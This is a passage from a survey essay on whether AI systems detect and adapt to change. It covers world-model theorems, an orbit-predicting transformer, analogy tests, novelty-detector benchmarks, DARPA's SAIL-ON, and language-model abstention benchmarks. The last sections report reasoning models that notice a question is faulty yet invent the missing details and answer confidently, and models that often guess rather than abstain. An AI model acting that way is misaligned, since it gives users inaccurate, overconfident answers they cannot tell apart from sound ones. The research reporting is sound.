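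The theorem is about adapting to a known change rather than noticing one, because the agent's policy takes a description of the change as an input. The commuter, likewise, heard the terms of the lottery before choosing. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to work out what follows from it.

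They argue in a footnote that the theorem also covers agents that receive no description. An agent that keeps its regret low without a description could do equally well with one by ignoring it, so it must have learned the model too. This argument is correct but applies only to agents that succeed. A commuter with no information about the gritting has to make the same choice every morning. Always driving loses 4 on average when there is no grit, and always taking the train loses 2 when there is. To do better, the commuter needs evidence that something has changed, and the theorem doesn't specify how an agent gets that evidence.

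### Agents that have to find out for themselves

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that is given no description of its world. It is in one of several possible worlds and can learn which one only from its own experience. They prove that if two worlds require different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each when it reaches that place.

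They illustrate this with a grid world in which a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of one arm, either the upper or the lower. In one version the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. Without memory, the agent reached the right end in only 19% of episodes. Choosing an arm at random would have succeeded in 50%, but the agent often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88%. The researchers also tried to tell from each network's internal activity which version the agent was in. When an agent first arrived at the fork, their guesses were no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor depends on the swap. Once an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, their guesses were right at least 97% of the time.

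This is a kind of noticing, because the agent tries an action and learns something about the world from the result. But it had met both versions in training, so it was finding out which of two familiar worlds it was in. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, a 2026 paper on planning when the change is unknown, the agent also assigns probabilities to a set of possible worlds. Like the coin-watcher whose hypotheses were both false, an agent that reasons this way cannot conclude that it is in a world missing from its set.

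Yamin and colleagues also show that an agent can tell two worlds apart without understanding how either works. At the fork, it only has to remember that pressing "up" led down. To prove that someone could reconstruct the local workings of the world from the agent's memory, they must also assume that the memory holds enough to predict how well each action would serve a wide range of other goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows a related result: if an agent has low average regret on a series of bets, its memory must distinguish any histories that lead to different predictions.

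### New goals in an unchanging world

Another theorem concerns agents that face new goals in the same environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can see the full state of its environment and pursue goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in sequence. Whatever the goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable (δ is now a failure rate). They prove that its choices reveal the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

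√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.06 when *n* is 201. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate the model it must have. The proof again relies on forced choices, such as whether the agent aims for the outcome to occur at most 20 times in 50 attempts or more often than that. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments they see only in part. The extension has exceptions, such as when every state looks the same. The best policies then don't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them.

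The result fails completely for short-sighted agents, which care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not have learned any of the probabilities. It needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is. This exception matters here because raising an alarm is a short-sighted task, in which a detector judges only whether the present input is odd. The theorem is about steering an environment, so it doesn't strictly apply to detectors, but it gives no reason to think that a good alarm must contain a world model.

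The environment in this theorem also never changes. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. If two features of the world always change together, an agent can plan without knowing which one drives the other, but it would need to know once someone changed one of them separately.

### A network that predicts orbits without using forces

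The theorems allow a system to do well at less demanding tasks without a causal model. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them by gravitational force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned about that force.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, all obeying Newton's laws, and recorded the planets' positions as sequences totalling 20 billion tokens, the units of data that language models read. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind those models, with 109 million parameters on these sequences. Its predictions of positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the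 error from assuming that the planet would stay put.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it a little further on a new task, to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this a simple calculation,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They supplied 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different laws, all nonsensical. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance altogether.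 When a simple program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions instead, the search found Newton's law all five times.

The exact formulas mean little, since such a search will probably return something odd for any set of inaccurate predictions. A more serious worry is that a planet's own mass barely affects its path, so no network could infer it from positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a nonsensical law. So although the network predicted orbits very well, it doesn't seem to have drawn on anything like Newton's law when it had to learn a closely related task.

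The researchers ran a small version of the test on three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system and the force at 10 of them, but was not told that these numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other 440 positions were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well behind the best models.

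### How to get Newton instead of Kepler

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the fault lay in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. They identified three inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that the network lacked.

One is spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more similar than those of distant ones, so it had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this poorly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the released network's representations of the bins, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot represent distances accurately is unlikely to learn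 a law that depends on them. Using fewer bins helps, and feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem.

Using plain numbers also makes a bias towards stability necessary. The network predicts a whole path by treating each prediction as the starting point for the next, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training teaches the network to correct for slight errors. With the right amount of noise, networks using plain numbers beat those using bins at every training set size that Liu and colleagues tried.

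These two changes still produced Kepler's ellipses. Getting Newton's force took a third bias, temporal locality, which means relying only on the immediate past. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²,

and acceleration is force divided by mass. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to supply the acceleration itself. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately a linear formula could recover force or the shape of the ellipse from the networks' internal activity:

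| Positions the network sees | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Transformers can learn to represent Newtonian forces, but the network that saw 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked that network, the Keplerian one. The researchers who restricted the other network to two positions already knew that Newton's equation needs only two, though preferring short histories would be a reasonable guess for many other physical systems.

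Liu and colleagues concede that they simplified the original set-up, that their method works only if one knows which quantity to look for, and that the network never outputs a law. They also used the same strength of gravity throughout, so the force per unit of mass depended only on where the planet was. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would use force for a new task, and reading a quantity from a network doesn't prove that it will, as OthelloGPT showed. Liu and colleagues think that coping with situations radically unlike the training data requires a grasp of mechanism, but they call this speculation.

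Neither group tested the networks under a different law of gravity. A good Kepler-style network would presumably mispredict an orbit under such a law, and the size of its error could signal that something had changed. But like the orrery, the network could not identify the cause.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Lewis and Mitchell's test with shuffled alphabets belongs to the same debate. It was a response to Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy. Lewis and Mitchell thought the models might be relying on how often they had seen the ordinary alphabet. In that alphabet, if *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* should become *ijkm*. Science News gives an example of an altered alphabet in which *b* and *u* have changed places, so *b* comes after *t* and *qrst* should become *qrsb*.

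Their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), checked whether the models had misunderstood the altered alphabets. The models could usually say which letter followed a given one, so a misunderstanding did not explain their errors. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models had trouble counting positions along an unfamiliar sequence. GPT-4 reached roughly human level once it could write and run code to do the counting. That is good evidence that it had grasped the analogies, since the code only counted letters and GPT-4 still had to work out which rule to apply.

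Results from newer models have made this dispute largely out of date. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 99% right when the rule involved adjacent letters and 97% when it involved letters two places apart. People had scored 51.5% on the harder version in an earlier study, and every model beat that except GLM-5.3, which scored 29.5%. The study shows that the weakness in the GPT models of 2024 was not a permanent limit of language models, but it doesn't establish a general ability to reason by analogy, because it used only one alphabet and six types of problem.

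Each problem in these tests includes the altered alphabet, so the model knows what has changed, just as the agent does in Richens and Everitt's theorem. One type of problem comes a little closer to testing whether the model notices something wrong, because the model has to find and replace a letter that breaks the sequence. Several models did worst on this type. When the letters were two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of these problems and GLM-5.3 solved 7%, though Long and colleagues caution that the reason can't be determined from the scores. A real test of noticing would leave out the new alphabet and let the model discover from examples that the usual order no longer held.

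### How much noticing depends on understanding

The theorems strongly support the structural account for one ability, responding well to a wide range of changes at the first attempt. They don't extend to flagging a change. Suppose the commuter doesn't know what grit does but has kept a tally showing ice on 20% of gritted mornings. If ice then appears on 8 of the next 10, the tally alone gives the commuter enough reason to suspect a change. If the road were unchanged and the mornings independent, the probability of ice on at least 8 of 10 would be about 1 in 13,000.

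The commuter cannot tell from the tally whether someone has diluted the salt, the nights have got colder or the road has a new surface. Finding out takes some knowledge of what ice depends on. But the commuter could skip the diagnosis and start a new tally, which after a few weeks would show whether driving was still worthwhile. Richens and Everitt exclude this option because their agent has to adapt without further training. Structural knowledge reduces the need for trial and error, whose consequences are minor for a commuter but can be very serious for a doctor.

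Understanding how the world works can also help with flagging. Salt works by lowering the freezing point of water, and it does very little at −20°C. A commuter who knows this can distrust the tally on the first exceptionally cold night, before any gritted road has iced over. A familiarity signal might flag that night too, but it might equally flag the first morning the gritting truck was painted green. Most alarms are false when novel cases are rare, so knowing which unusual features matter is very valuable. This is a better argument for structural understanding in flagging than the theorems provide, but it shows only that understanding would make alarms more selective, not that alarms require it.

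## Tests of detectors built to flag unfamiliar inputs

Most novelty detectors compute a score from the outputs or internal activity of an already trained image classifier, without modeling causes, and flag the image if the score passes a threshold.

### How a detector scores an image

Consider a classifier that sorts photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks. It first turns an image into a list of numbers called features, each of which responds to some pattern, such as fur or wheels. It then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits *L* into probabilities:

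p(*k*) = exp(*L_k*) / Σ exp(*L_c*),

where the sum runs over all the classes *c*. The simplest detector flags an image when the highest of these probabilities is low. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so an image that matches no class can get the same probabilities as one that matches several. The energy score keeps the missing information:

energy = −log Σ exp(*L_c*).

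Energy is high when every logit is low.

Other detectors ignore the logits and measure distance between features. They record the average features *μ_c* of each known class, then measure how far the new image's features *z* lie from the nearest average. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

min over *c* of (*z* − *μ_c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ_c*),

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the features, so that a deviation counts for more in directions where known images vary little. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves on this by first rescaling every list of features to the same length.

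All these scores can fail on the same inputs. Suppose the classifier has only three features (fur, wings and wheels), each class's logit is twice the matching feature, and each feature has a variance of 1. The average cat has a fur value of 3 and values of 0 for the other features. A dog, which the classifier has never seen, has a fur value of 2.8, and a cat half hidden behind a sofa has a fur value of 1.

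| | Dog | Half-hidden cat |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 99.3% (cat) | 78.7% (cat) |
| Energy | −5.6 | −2.2 |
| Squared distance from the average cat | 0.04 | 4 |

A classifier trained on cats, airplanes and trucks can use fur to identify cats, so it doesn't need to learn any feature that separates cats from dogs. In this example, every score rates the cat as more unfamiliar than the dog, so any threshold that flags the dog also flags the cat. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a real network on these three classes and found that its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats.

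Vision-language models offer another approach. Models such as CLIP learn from captioned images to place pictures and texts in a shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". The user supplies the known labels plus a list of "negative" labels for other things. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, describe the standard score, which is the share of an image's similarity that falls on the known labels:

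*s* = Σ_known exp(cos/τ) / (Σ_known exp(cos/τ) + Σ_negative exp(cos/τ)).

Here cos is the cosine similarity between image and label, and τ is a constant, often 0.01. If the dog image has a similarity of 0.25 to "cat" and 0.28 to the negative label "dog", *s* is about 0.05 and the detector flags the image. If the list omits "dog" and the closest negative label is "toaster", at 0.15, *s* is 0.99995 and the detector accepts the image as a cat.

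### Results on distant and closely related novelties

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because using a detector requires choosing a threshold, researchers also report FPR@95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. "Positive" here usually means known. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines FPR@95 as the share of novel images that the detector accepts when 95% of known images pass. It is therefore the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, not the false-alarm rate of a detector that catches 95% of novelties.

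In OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, the known images usually come from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. The "near" unfamiliar images, from the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets, belong to closely related classes. The "far" ones, from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, are more distant. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, averaged the results of 11 detectors over 11 classifiers. Their own detector, VarRatio, did best. It compares an image's distance from the nearest class with the spread of its distances from all classes. Xu and colleagues tested InterNeg, which chooses negative labels by comparing them with known images instead of known labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on a large classifier, EVA02-L.

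| Detector | Source | Near AUROC | Near misses | Far AUROC | Far misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Lee and Kang | 0.772 | 73% | 0.852 | 54% |
| Energy | Lee and Kang | 0.718 | 73% | 0.785 | 57% |
| *Mahalanobis++* | Lee and Kang | 0.799 | 64% | 0.923 | 34% |
| VarRatio | Lee and Kang | 0.820 | 60% | 0.938 | 29% |
| InterNeg | Xu and colleagues | 0.822 | 65% | 0.967 | 17% |
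| EVA02-L with the best detector for each dataset | Rozumnyi and colleagues | 0.947 | 25% | 0.976 | 9% |

*TINS* (2026), another detector that uses text labels, reports AUROCs of 0.814 on SSB-hard and 0.839 on NINCO, similar to InterNeg's result on near novelties. Most of these detectors miss more than half of the near novelties. If 1 image in 1,000 showed such a novelty, fewer than 1 in 100 of the images VarRatio flagged would show one.

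EVA02-L's results are much better but inflated. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector for each dataset after seeing the scores. EVA02-L had also been trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which SSB-hard takes its images, so many of those "novel" classes were probably not new to it.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. Their annotators reviewed 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class, and found 655 that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. EVA02-L missed 65% of these 655 images, and every combination of model and detector missed at least 51%.

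Text-label detectors depended heavily on their lists of negative labels. The vision-language model SigLIP2-g missed 69% of the novel images when the negative labels came from WordNet, a general dictionary database. It missed 51% when a GPT model had suggested 20 close relatives of each known class, and only 6% when given the correct labels for the novel images. So the model could represent the unfamiliar objects, but to detect most of them it needed someone to name them in advance.

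Some detectors instead learn from a sample of novel images. Researchers usually test these on other images from the same dataset, which Lee and Kang show is misleading. When they fitted a linear detector to a classifier's full set of features, it mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. On ImageNet, it missed 5% of novel images from the dataset it had trained on and 35% from a dataset it had not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it missed 26% and 80%.

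A badly built test can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests creating novel inputs by leaving some classes out of training, which works only if they really are left out. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traces an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, to a document test whose "novel" class, memos, was still in the training data. The detector had correctly treated memos as familiar. After retraining without memos, it scored 0.911.

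### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022 two computer scientists at Oregon State University proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that such detectors mainly respond to the absence of known features rather than the presence of new ones. A network learns features that help it recognise its known classes. A novel object triggers fewer of these features, so all the logits fall, and the detector registers the drop.

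Researchers found that a network trained on 6 of the 10 classes in a small image collection had about 10 strongly active features for a known object and about 6 for a novel one. To check that the missing features belonged to the objects and not the backgrounds, they blurred the objects in a set of photographs and recorded which features weakened. When they then showed the network new kinds of object, the features that had weakened accounted for nearly all the variation in its novelty scores.

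The hypothesis implies that hiding part of a known object should make it look novel, and blurring known objects cut the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. It also implies that training on extra classes should help, because the network learns more specific features. Adding 80 classes to the 10 known ones raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. Another prediction was that a detector using the highest logit would beat one using Mahalanobis distance. It did in the original tests, but in Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests, *Mahalanobis++* beat the highest logit on both near and far novelties. This is little evidence against the hypothesis, since distance from the known averages is also a familiarity signal.

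If the hypothesis is right, detectors should miss a novel object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the expected features. They should also miss a novel object that shares most of its features with a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", and it fits the poor results on novelties that resemble known classes. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) adds that methods relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network does not capture. For example, a lane-following system with no feature for snow could at best detect that the lane markings had become faint.

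Animals may have a similar limitation. The two researchers cite a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats later chased a rod held in the direction they knew and ignored it when someone turned it the other way.

### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to these scores will make them reliable, because probability and energy measure doubt about which known label applies, rather than novelty. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, which can cause such doubt, and detectors could barely tell these photographs from novel images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no known class, as about known images.

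Li and colleagues distinguished two sources of error in distance detectors. First, the features may not fully separate known images from novel ones. To test this, they trained a simple classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both kinds of image. On hard datasets even the oracle made errors. With DINOv2, a very large model trained on images from across the internet, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Second, distance detectors have no information about which features matter. Keeping only the most useful features raised the detectors' AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one kind of novelty made detection worse for others.

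The same two problems also occur with data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on five tasks that involve predicting material properties. In two of them, a probe trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs found a signal that the detectors missed. In the other three, even the probe did no better than chance.

Li and colleagues also examine the obvious repairs:

- **An extra class for "anything else".** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice.
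- **Training the classifier to be unsure about sample outliers.** This improved detection on most datasets but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, which the classifier should still recognise.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the classifier's own parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as the known data grow, although novel objects are still out there.

Larger models are the most promising answer to this argument. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that detection improves with model size, even on the SSB-hard and NINCO benchmarks. Li and colleagues agree that size helps but find that detection of hard novel inputs improves extremely slowly. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network, trained in different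 ways, and found that as accuracy rose, detection first improved and then worsened.

The argument is convincing for narrow classifiers, whose training doesn't require them to learn what separates a dog from a cat, but weaker for broadly trained models. SigLIP2-g's 6% miss rate with the right labels suggests that these models' features often contain the difference, although a detector still needs outside help to find it. A score that measures the wrong thing can also be useful if it tends to rise with novelty, as it clearly does for very unfamiliar inputs. But when a framework fails, the observations may look almost normal, as the result of Priestley's first test of oxygen did.

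### When the rules change midway

Image tests cover only flagging. From 2019 to 2023 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON that also tested diagnosis and adaptation. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reviews the programme. Ten teams built agents and six built the tests, and a firewall between the two groups kept the agents' designers from preparing for particular changes. The tasks included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and balancing a pole on a cart, as well as recognising images and activities.

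An agent first learned the ordinary version of a task. In each trial it then met a series of ordinary games or images until, at a point it was not told, the evaluators changed something. A strong conventional agent with no means of handling novelty served as the baseline. The programme defined eight types of change, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

| What changes | Chess example |
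|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one's own piece |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward a square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
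| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Three measures cover detection: the share of trials in which the agent raises an alarm only after the change, the number of games or images it needs to do so, and the share of trials with a false alarm beforehand. This is stricter than AUROC, because one early false alarm spoils the whole trial. Two ratios measure how well the agent copes:

reaction performance = (agent's score after the change) / (baseline's score before it)

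task improvement = (agent's score after) / (agent's score after + baseline's score after).

If the baseline's win rate falls from 80% before the change to 30% after it, and the agent wins 60% of games after the change, reaction performance is 0.75 and task improvement is 0.67. The evaluators also calculated both ratios for the first 10% of games after the change, and task improvement for the last 10%, to distinguish a quick response from gradual recovery.

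Holder and colleagues report that how well agents coped with a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. Some agents did well without detecting the change because their way of playing didn't rely on what had changed. The teams also developed ways for agents to characterise a change, but this did not significantly help the agents adapt. Agents had an advantage over image classifiers because they could experiment and see the results, while a classifier had to ask for labels. In a related test with altered physics in an Angry Birds simulator, people did better than the agents, though those agents predate today's models.

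These findings suggest that a game-playing agent can often adapt to a change without diagnosing it. But mistakes in Monopoly do little harm, and the agents had many games to recover. The descriptions may also have been too coarse to be useful, since a chess player who knows only that a change concerns "interactions" wouldn't know to stop capturing pieces.

SAIL-ON is a better test of framework failure than any collection of unfamiliar photographs, because the rules change and the agent has to keep playing. But the agents' designers knew a change was coming, so they could prepare the agents for one. A player can also describe every change listed in the chess table using ideas chess already has, such as pieces, squares and turns. None of these trials required a new theory, whereas explaining Mercury's orbit did.

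## Whether language models notice questions they cannot answer

An image detector can only accept or flag a picture, while a language model can respond to a question with "I don't know," a request for a missing detail, or an objection that the question makes no sense. The appropriate response depends on why the model can't answer.

A language model may be unable to answer a question because it lacks a fact. "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" is a sound question, and a model that has never come across Batkin only has to recognise that it doesn't know. Other questions leave out necessary information, as when someone whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight asks how much to give her without saying what she weighs. Others contain a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" To respond well to the dog and leopard questions, the model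 has to see that the question itself is faulty. They are small-scale framework failures, because each question rests on an assumption (that the details given are enough, or that some leopards have wings), and the model might reason from it without noticing.

### Results from AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of unanswerable questions, using more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. Some lack necessary information or rest on false premises. Others concern matters that nobody knows, matters of opinion, or facts that had changed since the models' training. For some datasets, the researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a baker who makes 24 rolls and sells 15 would be reduced to "How many rolls are left?"

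The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A small language model checked whether each response was an abstention, counting requests for clarification, corrections of the premise and clear expressions of doubt. Its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

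The models did well only on questions whose answers nobody knows. They abstained on nearly all the questions in one such dataset, but on almost none of the medical questions stripped of all information about the patient. They had persistent trouble with missing information, false premises and matters of opinion. When the models did abstain, they were usually right to, so most of their errors were failures to abstain. Model size made almost no difference, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

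Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, trained to write out their working at length before answering, with the models they were built from. Reasoning training cut abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had made the models more accurate on answerable questions. The researchers then stopped one reasoning model, s1.1, at different points between 512 and 4,096 tokens of working. With more working, it answered more questions correctly, but it abstained no more often, and on some datasets less often. It often made up the missing details and solved the resulting problem.

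False premises may be a partial exception. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o on two of the false-premise datasets, though not overall. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning helps, but it should help with checking a premise such as whether leopards have wings.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Reasoning models can notice that something is wrong with a question and still invent details to answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues found plenty of doubt in the models' written reasoning, followed by a definite final answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) describes the same pattern in questions that lacked a necessary premise. Reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as they did on well-posed questions. They often spotted the gap early, but then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user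 had meant. Models without reasoning training gave shorter responses and identified the gap more readily. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models also have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, and still fail to abstain.

At least when information was missing, these models often flagged the gap but failed to act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite answers to problems that have one. Training only on solvable problems gives a model good reason to treat an unsolvable one as a problem it has misread.

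Newer models still tend to answer questions they cannot answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examines prompts that leave out what the question is about, like "When did she become prime minister?" Models attempted an answer 471 times, and 52% of those answers were wrong. The model stated whom or what it had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 cases (5.7%). The 471 attempts exclude cases in which a model asked for clarification, so the 5.7% does not measure how often models notice the gap. But a user who did get an answer could rarely tell that the model had filled in part of the question.

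Hedging was a poor sign that a prompt was incomplete or that an answer was wrong. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete prompts and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all prompts, hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

### Easy questions, repeated

A model that can notice a faulty question may not do so every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They collected examples of embarrassing errors from social media and started from five kinds of failure, one of which was false-premise questions. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Each family grew from a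 seed prompt that at least one of five earlier 2026 models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the test deliberately concentrates on areas where models have made mistakes.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and given four tries, they could solve every family of prompts. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, the five averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Weaker models fell much further, with a gap of up to 80 percentage points between what they could do at least once and what they could do reliably.

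Small error rates matter more when a model works through many steps without supervision. If a model has a 97% chance of handling each step correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get through ten steps without a mistake only 74% of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. That makes sense if the model misreads the picture at the outset. Reasoning can expose a contradiction between two statements, but if the model sees steam over a mug that has none, its later steps may all be consistent with that error. The problem is milder than the one facing Wray and colleagues' vehicle near the volcano, because the picture contains the missing detail and a better model or a second look could recover it.

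### How often current models guess

There is much better data on whether models notice that they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats abstentions as neutral. A score of 0 means a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025, the best model scored only 4.8 out of 100.

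The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Lucky guesses are excluded because they count as knowledge, and a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

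The figures for autumn 2026 come from that page, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
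| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

General ability can't explain this spread. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were one point apart on the firm's overall index of model capability, yet their guessing rates were 11% and 50%. The tiny LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, lower than most of the leading models. Knowledge doesn't explain it either. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest main score, 67. But if that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

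The most likely explanation is that companies reward abstention to different degrees in training or give their models different examples of when to abstain, but they have not published enough to confirm this. Effort settings also complicate the comparison, because Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was almost three times as high at high effort as at medium. This result comes from one model on one test, but it is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning tends to reduce abstention.

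Low rates on this test show that a model can decline to answer when it lacks a fact. They show little about whether it would object to a faulty question, because the test isn't supposed to contain any. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous or erroneous questions when it updated the test in October, as a test of knowledge requires.

### Known names and the default refusal

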